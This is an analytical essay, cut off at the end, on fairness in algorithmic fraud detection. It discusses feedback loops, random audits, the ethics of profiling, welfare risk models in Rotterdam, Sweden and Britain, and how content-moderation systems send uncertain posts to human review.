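Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how a simple version of the loop behaves. In their model, an urn contains red balls for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for recorded crimes in another. Each day, a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

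If the two areas have equal crime rates, each area's share of visits eventually settles at a random level, drawn from a beta distribution that depends on the starting numbers. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the red area usually ends up with between 50% and 70% of the visits, and the officer never learns that the areas have the same crime rate. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, all the visits eventually go to the 11% area.

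This process can take a very long time, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the 11% area would get 90% of the visits only after about three trillion recorded crimes. The process is much faster if old records expire, as they do in systems that train only on recent data.

The proof assumes that the officer picks areas at random in proportion to the records, finds crime at its true rate, and counts crimes but not visits. It also assumes that nobody else reports crime. Ensign and colleagues show that reports from residents weaken the loop but generally don't remove it. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, one of two areas should have received 56.7% of the policing but ended up with all of it when the records included only crimes that officers found themselves.

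Their remedy is to discard some of the findings. If officers spend 90% of their visits in one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In the simulations, this brought the shares close to the correct values. A benefits agency could do something similar if it recorded its checks as well as its findings, but it would still have to check some people in every group.

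### The Home Office's visa-sorting tool

Critics accused Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, of running such a loop. From 2015 its "streaming tool" rated visa applications green, amber or red. The score combined the applicant's nationality with 12 months of data on "immigration harm" and details such as occupation and reason for travel, according to *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020), a report by the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration.

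The colour affected how closely officials checked an application. An earlier inspection report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), describes extra checks on amber and red applications, such as verifying documents and phoning employers. Staff in Croydon had a daily target of 75 decisions on green visit applications but 25 on red ones. In early 2017 they refused 3.6% of green applications, 18.9% of amber ones and 51.4% of red ones.

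These rates don't show how many refusals the colours caused, since the tool was supposed to pick out weak applications. But the procedure made it easier to follow the colours. According to Bolt, officials needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when they had made no extra checks and received no adverse information.

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) sets out the charity's argument that applicants of "suspect" nationalities were more likely to be rejected, and that the rejections then justified keeping those nationalities on the suspect list. The Home Office dropped the tool that August, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*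 (2020) reports, so no court ruled on the argument.

Official documents support part of it. British law lets ministers authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities. The Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA) quotes the 2011 authorisation, under which a nationality could qualify because of its proportion of "UK visa refusals, adverse decisions or breaches" of immigration law in one of the previous three months. Under that rule, refusals could justify more scrutiny, which could lead to more refusals.

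However, the rule was older than the tool, and a new authorisation replaced it in February 2015. The government's statement on the new authorisation, available on the website Parallel Parliament (2015), refers more generally to "statistical and intelligence-based evidence", with a quarterly review. Bolt lists "Previous Refusals" among the standard building blocks of the sorting process but doesn't say that they affected nationality scores. Home Office managers told the 2017 inspectors that the tool used data on known abuses, such as breaking visa conditions after arrival. EIN, an immigration law news service, quotes JCWI's legal director, Patel, as writing that refusals did feed back into the risk score, but this is one party's account. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the Home Office admitted having a list of riskier countries but did not publish it.

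The documents therefore show that refusals could lead to closer scrutiny under the 2011 rules, and make it plausible, but not certain, that they could do so in the tool itself. If the scores had depended only on breaches after arrival, refusals might even have reduced later scrutiny, because nobody can overstay a visa they didn't get.

The Home Office first replaced the tool with four questions about each applicant's travel history, income, employment and length of stay. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) reports that the department brought back a list of nationalities in October 2021.

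### Experiments on bank account fraud

A bank that blocks an application to open an account never finds out whether it was fraudulent, but it eventually learns of the frauds it lets through. A benefits agency has the opposite problem, since it learns mainly about the people it flags.

In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) at Feedzai, a fraud detection software company, studied more than 500,000 applications to a large bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They assigned each applicant to an invented group, A or B, and introduced different biases into the data. They tested six types of model, with thresholds set to flag 5% of honest applicants overall.

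| Bias introduced | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A has 90% or 99% of the applicants but is otherwise the same as B | Error rates equal on average, but sometimes very unequal in a single sample |
| Fraud is two or four times as common in A | More honest people flagged in A, fewer frauds missed |
| Fraud is equally common but harder to recognise in A | More honest people flagged in A, and more frauds missed |
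| False fraud labels make A look twice as fraudulent as B | More honest people flagged in A |
| Missing fraud labels hide that A has twice as much fraud | Error rates roughly equal |

The last two rows simulate selective labels and show that bad data can hurt a group or protect it. False labels also made the models' flags on A less likely to be correct. Hiding group membership from the models was enough to balance the error rates when fraud was more common in A, but it widened the gap in false positive rates when fraud was harder to recognise in A.

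The companion paper *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) simulated this feedback loop by retraining a model over four rounds, treating every blocked application as fraud. Most of those labels would have been wrong. About 100 of every 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and a 5% false positive rate means the model wrongly flags 495 of the legitimate ones. If the model catches half the frauds and the bank later discovers the rest, 495 of the 595 applications labeled as fraud in the new training data are legitimate.

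In each round, the researchers set the threshold so that the false positive rate appeared to be 5%. The true rate for older applicants rose from 8% to 30%, and the gap between older and younger applicants widened. Using a separate threshold for each age group didn't reliably stop this, since the researchers had to set both with the same faulty labels. Discarding old data brought the apparent and true rates closer together but widened the gap between the age groups. A bank that investigated some of its blocked applications would probably do better, because it could correct some of the labels.

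### What random checks reveal

The main remedy is to check some people at random, whatever their scores. (A bank would instead have to let some flagged applications through and accept the losses.) A random sample lets an agency estimate each group's true base rate, how many wrong claims its model misses, and how often the model flags compliant people. It can also reveal kinds of error nobody was looking for.

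For a base rate *p* and *n* random checks, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If 5% of claims are wrong, about 200 checks give an estimate within 3 percentage points, and about 1,800 give one within 1 point. The size of the population hardly matters unless it is small, but each group needs its own sample. Comparing groups can take many more checks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between base rates of 4% and 8%, an agency needs about 550 checks in each group. For rates of 4% and 5%, it needs about 6,700 in each.

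At a base rate of 5%, 95% of the people chosen have done nothing wrong. Their checks can also be more burdensome than usual, because a check has to be thorough to reveal the truth.

### Combining random and targeted audits

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, looked for a way to make each IRS audit serve both purposes. The IRS audits roughly 15,000 returns a year at random to measure unpaid tax, and selects others because they look risky. The team's method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, combines the two in four steps:

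1. A model predicts how much tax an audit of each return would uncover. The agency can choose to audit the few highest predictions automatically.
2. The method sorts the other returns into bins with similar predictions.
3. It draws bins at random, favouring those with higher predictions, and picks a return at random from each bin it draws. An adjustable setting determines how strongly it favours risky returns.
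4. After the audits, it weights each result by one divided by that return's chance of selection.

The weighting corrects for the extra attention to risky returns. Suppose 100 taxpayers each have a 50% chance of an audit and another 900 each have a 2% chance. The agency audits 50 of the first group and finds 20 wrong returns, and audits 18 of the second and finds one. Each finding in the risky group counts as two and the one in the low-risk group counts as 50, so the estimate is 90 wrong returns among 1,000 taxpayers. The unweighted hit rate, 31%, would far overstate the base rate. The method's weakness is that one more finding among the low-risk returns would raise the estimate from 90 to 140.

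Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on research audits from 2006 to 2014, with 600 selections a year. The last two columns concern their estimates of the average underreported tax.

| Selection method | Tax found | Audits with no change | Average error (bias) | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
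| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bins, more revenue | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bins, steadier estimates | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

The adaptive method found over three times as much tax as random selection, and almost as much as choosing only the highest predictions. At 600 audits a year, it would also put about 90 fewer people through a pointless audit each year than random selection would.

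The adaptive method's estimates are right on average but vary a lot. In this test, the simpler mixture of high predictions and random audits would usually have come closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates like the mixture's unacceptable for many public agencies, because they rely on a model's predictions about people who are seldom audited and so may be consistently wrong. This is a good reason to be cautious when comparing groups, since the error could fall mostly on one of them. The adaptive method sorts returns by predicted tax, so it doesn't guarantee enough audits in each group either. An agency would have to add that requirement.

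### Is it fair to check people without suspicion?

Random checks conflict with the idea that people should be checked only when there is evidence against them. Someone with a 1% chance of an error may face the same demands as someone with a 50% chance, just to produce a statistic. Henderson and colleagues cite this objection and the complaint that random audits neglect areas of known noncompliance.

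One reply is that a random sample singles nobody out. This answers a complaint about discrimination, but not a complaint about pointless checks.

A better reply is that the random sample may reduce the total number of compliant people checked. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 targeted checks, which find 2,000 wrong claims and bother 8,000 compliant people. It then replaces 2,000 of those checks with random ones, which find 100 wrong claims and bother 1,900 compliant people. If the better data raise the hit rate of the remaining 8,000 targeted checks from 20% to 23.75%, the agency still finds 2,000 wrong claims and bothers 8,000 compliant people in total. Any further improvement would mean fewer compliant people are checked. Whether the data would improve the model that much is an empirical question, and an agency that never uses its sample to correct the model can't make this argument.

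The agency can also reduce the burden of random checks by paying benefits as normal during a check, or by compensating the people it picks. It needs reliable findings too, because biased reviewers would distort even the results of a random sample.

The objection is strongest for small programmes. Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If they had been split evenly between two groups with base rates of about 5%, the city would have had to check about 1,100 applications to measure each rate to within one percentage point. It would have done better to accept a rougher estimate or combine samples from several years.

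## Which traits may count as grounds for suspicion: welfare fraud detection

Suppose an agency knows from random checks that 8% of recent migrants' claims are wrong, compared with 4% of everyone else's. It would find more errors per check if it checked recent migrants more often. A woman who arrived last year has filled in her form correctly. May the agency check her because other recent migrants have a higher error rate?

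When welfare agencies choose which facts about a claimant go into a fraud detection model, they decide which traits may count as grounds for suspicion, often without discussing the question. Philosophers have debated it under the name *profiling*, mostly in the context of police searches.

### The argument for profiling

Risse and Zeckhauser's *Racial Profiling* (2004) defines racial profiling as police action that relies on race, ethnicity or national origin "and not merely on the behavior of an individual". Police can therefore be profiling even when they respond partly to behaviour, for example if they stop 40% of black drivers and 20% of white drivers who break the speed limit by the same amount.

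Applied to welfare, their argument has four premises:

1. Members of a group have a higher rate of the wrongdoing that the agency is looking for.
2. Checking that group more closely prevents more wrongdoing than any other measure with the same cost and disruption.
3. This benefit outweighs the burden on the group's compliant members.
4. Choosing people in this way is not unfair to them and doesn't violate their rights.

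Risse and Zeckhauser assume the first two and argue that the other two hold in a range of plausible cases. They accept that racial profiling would be obviously illegitimate without the first two. The second doesn't follow from the first, because the trait may be useless once the agency knows other facts. For example, if migrants' claims are wrong more often only because more migrants have irregular earnings, the agency can check claims with irregular earnings and ignore where people were born.

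They also limit the argument to public security, and to situations in which officers must decide quickly or deal with large numbers of people. They write that in most other areas there is a strong case for using much more information about individuals. Welfare agencies deal with large numbers of people, but they hold detailed records on each claimant and rarely have to decide within minutes. They should therefore find it harder than a traffic officer would to show that a group trait adds anything to what they already know.

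Officials sometimes defend profiling more bluntly. *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* (Williamson, 2025), an article for the left-wing outlet Novara Media, quotes a director at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) as saying, "You have to [have] bias to catch fraudsters." This is true in the sense that any method better than random selection treats some claims as more suspicious than others, but it doesn't help to decide which traits should make a claim suspicious.

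### Judging individuals by their group

A common objection is that profiling fails to treat people as individuals. Lever's *Racial Profiling and the Political Philosophy of Race* says one branch of the debate is about when generalisations about a group may be used to judge a particular person. The migrant in the example could point out that the agency has no evidence against her personally, and that 92 out of 100 people like her have made correct claims.

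The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives the standard reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003): nobody can avoid generalising. Even evidence that seems specific to one person depends on generalisations. An unexplained bank transfer counts against a claimant only because undeclared income is more common among people with such transfers.

This defeats the objection in its simplest form, but the transfer and the place of birth still differ. Undeclared work tends to produce transfers, so a claimant who did no such work is less likely to have one in her account. She can also explain the transfer, perhaps by showing that her brother repaid a loan. Her place of birth would be the same whether or not she had declared her earnings, and she has nothing to explain about it. An agency therefore has reason to prefer evidence that depends on what the claimant did, even when a group trait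 predicts errors equally well.

### Adding to existing disadvantage

Another objection, from Hosein (2018), is that a group's history and social position affect whether profiling it is permissible. On this view, profiling African Americans or Muslims is wrong even if it reduces crime, but profiling white men may be acceptable. Part of the reason is *expressive harm*, the harm a practice does through the message it sends, such as that members of a group are natural suspects.

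Risse and Zeckhauser reply that much of the harm people attribute to profiling comes from the racism surrounding it. They add that someone can support both profiling and far-reaching measures against racial inequality. They even argue, with qualifications, that profiling may be in the interest of the African American community.

These replies work less well for welfare. A check can harm people by delaying a payment or requiring a home visit, whatever message it sends. Honest migrants also gain little when an agency recovers money from dishonest ones. Some traits that predict errors, such as debt, are also reasons people need benefits, so a model that uses these traits directs more checks to those least able to cope with a delay.

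### How profiling could increase fraud

Both objections allow that profiling might work, but the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt questions this in *Against Prediction* (2007). People may cheat less when they expect to be checked, and the strength of this reaction, which economists call *elasticity*, may differ between groups. Harcourt argues that if the profiled group reacts less than everyone else, profiling it will probably increase crime overall.

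Suppose an agency has 80,000 claimants from a majority and 20,000 from a minority. It makes 10,000 checks, at first picking 10% of each group at random. It then moves 2,000 checks from the majority to the minority, because a larger share of the minority cheats. In the majority, each one-point drop in the chance of a check raises the share who cheat by 0.4 percentage points. In the minority, each one-point rise in that chance lowers the share who cheat by only 0.1 points, perhaps because its members have fewer other ways to earn money.

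| | Equal checking | Minority profiled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority: chance of a check | 10% | 7.5% |
| Majority: people who cheat | 4,000 (5%) | 4,800 (6%) |
| Minority: chance of a check | 10% | 20% |
| Minority: people who cheat | 1,600 (8%) | 1,400 (7%) |
| Total who cheat | 5,600 | 6,200 |
| Cheats found in 10,000 checks | 560 | 640 |

After the change, 600 more people cheat, yet the hit rate rises from 5.6% to 6.4%, so a manager who looked only at the hit rate would think the change had worked. The statistician Cosma Shalizi likewise points out in a review of Harcourt's book that searches can become much more successful while crime rises. Shalizi compares this to a trick for beating security screening, but notes that Harcourt's version doesn't require anyone to plan or coordinate.

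Shalizi also stresses that the majority is larger. In this simple version, however, the sizes of the groups cancel out, because moving *m* checks changes the number of cheats by

*m* × (0.4 − 0.1),

or 600 when *m* is 2,000. Nor is lower elasticity always enough. Elasticity compares percentage changes, and the minority starts with more cheating, so a given percentage fall there removes more cheats per person. For a small shift away from equal checking, the minority's elasticity would have to be less than five eighths of the majority's before total fraud rose.

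In another review, Moskos finds the argument more intriguing in theory than in practice, and thinks the book is weakest where it relies on people responding rationally to punishment. Harcourt concedes that data on police searches don't measure elasticity or how much each group offends. In welfare, many errors are also honest mistakes that no threat of a check would deter. The argument therefore gives agencies a good reason not to treat a rising hit rate as proof of success, but no evidence that their models have increased fraud. If the profiled group reacted more strongly than the majority, profiling could reduce fraud.

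### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam's welfare model used many of the traits that trouble critics of profiling. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes.

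Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the source code, the list of 315 variables and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data, but sent charts of each variable in a web file. The file's code turned out to contain the training records, without names or postcodes, so reporters could run the model on real people's data, though they didn't know who had broken the rules.

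The model consisted of 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, such as whether they were female. Each new tree corrected errors of the earlier ones, and together they produced a score between 0 and 1. The city had trained the model on past investigations labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but the "yes fraud" label also covered unintentional breaches.

The reporters first compared groups as they appeared in the data, for example by counting how many men and women had scores in the top tenth. For a second test, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. This isolates the effect of a trait because everything else about each person stays the same.

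| Trait | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | Trait changed | 2.22 times as likely to be flagged |
| Woman instead of man | Trait changed | 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Younger instead of older | Trait changed | Average score rises by up to 0.109, from 0.45 to 0.559 |
| Parent | Groups as recorded | 1.7 times as common among the flagged as in the data |
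| Parent of one child | Trait changed | Flagged 1.09 times as often as average |
| Financial difficulties | Groups as recorded | More than twice as likely to be flagged as people without them |

Lighthouse Reports also tested combinations of traits. When it changed everyone's traits in the data to those of a migrant mother with several high-risk characteristics, more than 26% crossed the threshold, over five times as many as when it changed them to those of a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics. The reporters chose traits they already knew would raise the score, so this ratio shows how far apart the model could place two people rather than the gap between typical migrants and citizens.

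The method can't show whether the first premise of the profiling argument was true in Rotterdam. Without the outcomes, the reporters could not tell whether women or people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often, or calculate hit rates for each group. Some of the people they created may have had combinations of traits that rarely occur in practice, such as being over 60 with a young child. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results. The findings apply to the version of the model used in 2020 and 2021, although 70% of its variables were the same in 2017–18.

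The evidence against the second premise is better. In the city's own tests, the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. Random investigations found some breach in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to the hit rate, investigating 1,000 people would uncover about 315 breaches with the model and 210 with random selection. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing", which overstates the case, since 105 extra findings have some value. But the city could have given up those findings and investigated people at random, without singling out any group.

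The model's treatment of young people is especially hard to defend. Age mattered more than any other variable, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The city also concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands have low literacy too.

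Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025) that officials could have found these biases before introducing the model by studying its variables alongside the history of Dutch welfare policy. The variables included language courses, household composition and past relationships, and the chapter traces suspicion of single migrant mothers back to the 1970s. Reading the list of variables would have been an easy way to spot potential problems, but it would not have shown how large each effect was, or always its direction. For instance, Turkish speakers were under-represented among the people Rotterdam's model rated high risk.

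### Why removing a trait doesn't remove the pattern

Deleting nationality or sex from an agency's data often fails to prevent discrimination because other variables act as *proxies*, meaning they carry information about the deleted trait.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claimants are migrants and the rest are citizens, and that 8% of the migrants' claims are wrong, compared with 4% of the citizens'. 80% of the migrants and 5% of the citizens have taken a Dutch course, which has no effect on whether a claim is wrong. The agency checks anyone whose claim has a risk of being wrong above 6%.

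If the model uses nationality, it assigns every migrant a risk of 8% and every citizen a risk of 4%, and the agency checks all the migrants. If the agency deletes nationality, the model estimates that 7.2% of claims from people who took the course are wrong, compared with 4.2% of other claims. The agency then checks everyone who took the course, which is 80% of the migrants and 5% of the citizens. These 40 citizens have a true risk of only 4% and were not checked before.

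Deleting the course from the data as well may not help, since the model could use neighbourhood or the number of appointments with an interpreter instead. Rotterdam's model had about 20 variables on language alone. The same problem arose with parents. They were heavily over-represented among the people the model flagged, but changing a person's record to make them a parent had only a small effect on their score. Most of the difference came from other variables, such as how long a person's relationship had lasted, which would have remained in the data even if the number of children had been deleted.

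An agency can test whether a trait is merely a proxy for migrant status by comparing people within each group. If migrants who took the course make no more errors than migrants who didn't, and the same is true of citizens, having taken it only indicates who is a migrant. If irregular earnings predict errors in both groups, they are useful evidence even if they are more common among migrants.

One way to remove the effect of a proxy is to include nationality when training the model, then score everyone as though they had the same average nationality. In the example, a model trained with both variables would give the course no weight, so all claimants would have a risk of 4.8% and nobody would be checked because of the course. But this method, like the test, requires the agency to know people's nationality. It also doesn't change the effect of irregular earnings, so migrants might still face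 more checks.

### Sweden's checks on parents

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses a model to score applications from parents who take time off work to look after a sick child, and investigates those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how the agency refused reporters' requests for information for three years. The reporters got data on outcomes, but not the model itself, from the agency's supervisory authority, which had concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment.

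The data cover 6,129 people investigated in 2017. The model chose 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases let us estimate how often each group makes mistakes, which we could not do with the Rotterdam data. In the table, a figure of 2 means that a group's rate is twice that of its comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Selection rate | False positive rate | Hit rate |
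| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | Men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree | University degree | 3.3 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median | Income above the median | 3.0 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence of discrimination is clearest for women. In the random sample, they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them slightly less often. Under Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test, this pattern indicates a double standard. The evidence is not conclusive, because the gap in hit rates is small and a sample of about 590 women and 460 men could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points in their mistake rates.

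The pattern in hit rates is reversed for the other three groups. Checks on people with a foreign background, for example, found mistakes more often than checks on people with a Swedish background, so an official could argue that the evidence justified the extra attention. A compliant parent with a foreign background could still object to being 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as a compliant parent with a Swedish background. The absolute risk was small, however. If the model scored all 977,730 applicants that year, as Lighthouse Reports assumes, it selected about 0.6% of women and 0.4% of men.

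A mistake in an application doesn't prove that a parent cheated. To estimate fraud, the agency had caseworkers check a random sample of applications, and counted an application as fraudulent if it had been paid wrongly for two or more days. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. If the agency had required four days, the figure would have been just over 6%. Court records give little support to the higher figure, though they can't settle the matter because fraud is hard to prove. The agency sent 1,686 cases to the police in 2022, and the next year prosecutors reported 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains among 1,054 outcomes.

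The agency later designed its own fairness test. It compares each group's share of the people the model selects with that group's share of a random sample. A group fails only if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. The agency then checks how often the model is right, but only for groups that fail this comparison.

The test allows large differences. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share could fall to just over 22% without failing the test. The model would then select about three and a half times as many women as men. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only university graduates failed the first step, because their share had halved, but they passed the second.

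The Social Insurance Agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that being wrongly selected more often is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also said that its models are more accurate than random selection and that risk-based checks are standard practice. The argument about human investigators is weak, since an investigation can be intrusive even if it clears the person. And if being wrongly selected more often were not a disadvantage, the agency's own fairness test would have no purpose. When reporters asked why it had created the test, the agency said only that this was "appropriate".

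The agency refused Lighthouse Reports' request for more recent data, arguing that the data would help people avoid its controls. The 2017 figures can't show whether the model still treats these groups differently. In France, where the family benefits agency also scores claimants, Lighthouse Reports obtained code and model files that it could run, as in Rotterdam, but no data on outcomes. It could therefore test how traits affected scores, but not whether the checks were justified.

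### Dutch student grants and childcare benefits

Two other Dutch cases are better known than Rotterdam's, but there is less evidence about their algorithms. From 2011 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk-scoring system to look for fraud. Van Schie and colleagues cite a group of lawyers who reported that 97% of their 397 clients accused of fraud had a migration background.

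The 97% figure describes only people who went to those lawyers, not everyone whom DUO checked. Students from migrant families may have been more likely to hear of the lawyers or to need their help. The figure also doesn't show how many students with a migration background had received grants. Even so, an even-handed system could produce 97% only if the lawyers' clients were extraordinarily unrepresentative of the students checked. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination in the checks.

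In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and demanded money back from them. It chose whom to investigate partly by using a machine learning model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for using Dutch nationality as an input, but the extent of the model's role in the affair remains unclear. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

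The tax authority also kept a list of suspected fraudsters, the FSV. van Schie and colleagues report that it led to 26,000 people being wrongly accused of tax fraud, and that it recorded details such as a "non-western appearance" and donations to mosques. Officials had written down these details themselves, so the problem did not come from a machine finding an obscure proxy. Officials also decided what counted as suspicious and how severely to treat the people they accused, so algorithms did not cause all the harm in either affair.

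### The figures from Britain's benefits department

A British case shows how little an assurance about a model's inputs can reveal. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into complaints about DWP's model for Universal Credit advances. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP showed the IMA classified information that satisfied it that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA closed the case in August.

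Yet DWP has found that the model flags people who aren't UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those who are. Both statements can be true if the model uses other information that differs between the two groups. The words "or similar" may mean that DWP has removed the obvious proxies, but others could remain. The difference could also come from information that predicts fraud in both groups. Without a list of the variables, nobody outside DWP can tell what causes the difference.

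DWP's fairness assessment for 2024–25 compares groups by how often the model flags them and how often staff then refuse the advance. DWP counts such a refusal as a correct flag.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
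| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for the over-65s is less alarming than it looks, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit and they made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. If 40% of the flags on people aged 35 to 44 were correct, only about 23% of those on the older group would be, and the older group's false positive share would be around 3.6 times as high. As with Swedish women, the higher selection rate and lower hit rate suggest that the model flags people in this group on weaker evidence.

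The evidence about nationality is more ambiguous. Flags on foreigners and UK nationals are correct about equally often, as many defenders of a single threshold would hope. DWP's report calls the two rates equivalent in one place but refers to a "reduced likelihood" of correct flags for foreigners in another, though the difference is not statistically significant. However, equal hit rates also mean that foreigners have at least 2.27 times the false positive share of UK nationals.

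DWP regards a result as good if the rate at which a group is flagged and the share of those flags that are correct are both higher than for the comparison group, or both lower. This is a poor test because it considers the direction of the differences but not their size. Couples pass because they are flagged slightly less often than single people and the flags are correct less often. But flags on couples are only about a quarter as likely to be correct, so if 40% of the flags on single claimants are right, about 90% of those on couples are mistakes.

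The assessment also covers only one protected characteristic, age. (DWP says nationality isn't one, although the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race.) It has no results for sex, ethnicity or disability because too few of the people whom the model flagged had answered DWP's optional equality questions. DWP warns against using the results for couples and illness as estimates for marriage and disability. Big Brother Watch describes documents that show disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness across the advances model and several other pilot tools.

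DWP concluded that discrimination was a minimal concern because a person reviews every flagged request and the typical delay is one day. It still promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. Retraining may help if the model has become outdated, but it may not if staff refuse some groups too readily, because the new model would learn from those refusals.

The stakes are higher for the model DWP is now testing, which helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK reported that researchers had warned that some claimants could be put at a disadvantage. In October 2026, DWP told Parliament that no such model refers claims directly for fraud investigation. This offers little reassurance, because the department doesn't count reviews as fraud investigations. Yet the same answer lists an expansion of these reviews, for claims "at risk of being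 incorrect", among its measures against fraud and error.

One man whose claim was reviewed told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence put him under serious "psychological strain". If the new model were as inaccurate about people in their late fifties as the advances model appears to be, its mistakes would do them much more harm than a day's delay.

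## Being checked because the system is unsure: content moderation queues

Tax and welfare models flag people whose cases resemble ones that turned out to be wrong. Content moderation systems also send posts to human moderators when the model's score is inconclusive. A post may be held for review because it looks like hate speech, or because it mixes two languages in a way that was rare in the model's training data. In the second case, the user has given no grounds for suspicion, so it is hard to defend the check in the usual way, by saying that the evidence justified it.

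### Two thresholds instead of one

An agency with a single threshold checks the cases with the highest scores. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a rule with two thresholds, where the model decides the cases with low and high scores and passes those in between to a person. A platform using this rule publishes posts below the lower threshold, blocks posts above the upper one, and leaves the rest to a moderator. The posts with the strongest evidence against them are therefore blocked without a human check.

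Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure how unsure a model is by *entropy*. For a probability *p*, it is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is zero when the score *p* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 when *p* is 0.5. A rule that refers every case with entropy above 0.72 covers scores between 0.2 and 0.8. But a platform that considers missed hate speech worse than a needless review will set its lower threshold well below 0.2. It may then treat a post with a 5% chance of being hateful as too uncertain to publish.

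Suppose a platform uses a model to score how likely each post is to be hateful. It publishes posts that score below 3%, blocks those above 80% and reviews the rest. It receives 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and 100 posts in each language are hateful. The model was trained on plenty of text in the first language but little in the second, so it gives half the posts in the second language a score of 10%, the average for all posts.

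| | Common language | Rarer language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score 1%, published | 900 | 450 |
| Score 10%, reviewed | 0 | 500 |
| Score 91%, blocked | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless posts reviewed | 0 | 450 |
| Harmless posts blocked without review | 9 | 4 or 5 |

The scores are right on average in both languages, and the thresholds are the same. Yet half the people who write in the rarer language have to wait, and nobody else does. They also benefit, because the platform is less likely to block their harmless posts without human review. How much this helps depends on whether the moderators can read the language.

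Sargeant and colleagues, whose main concern is whether sending uncertain cases to manual review is lawful in Britain, distinguish two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from limits in the model's knowledge, such as too little data. An organisation can reduce epistemic uncertainty by collecting better data, so it bears some responsibility for the delays it causes. In lending, for example, groups that banks used to turn away may have thin credit histories. Sargeant and colleagues point out that applicants from these groups may then face manual review more often. Manual review makes them wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get.

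### The same posts in English and Tamil

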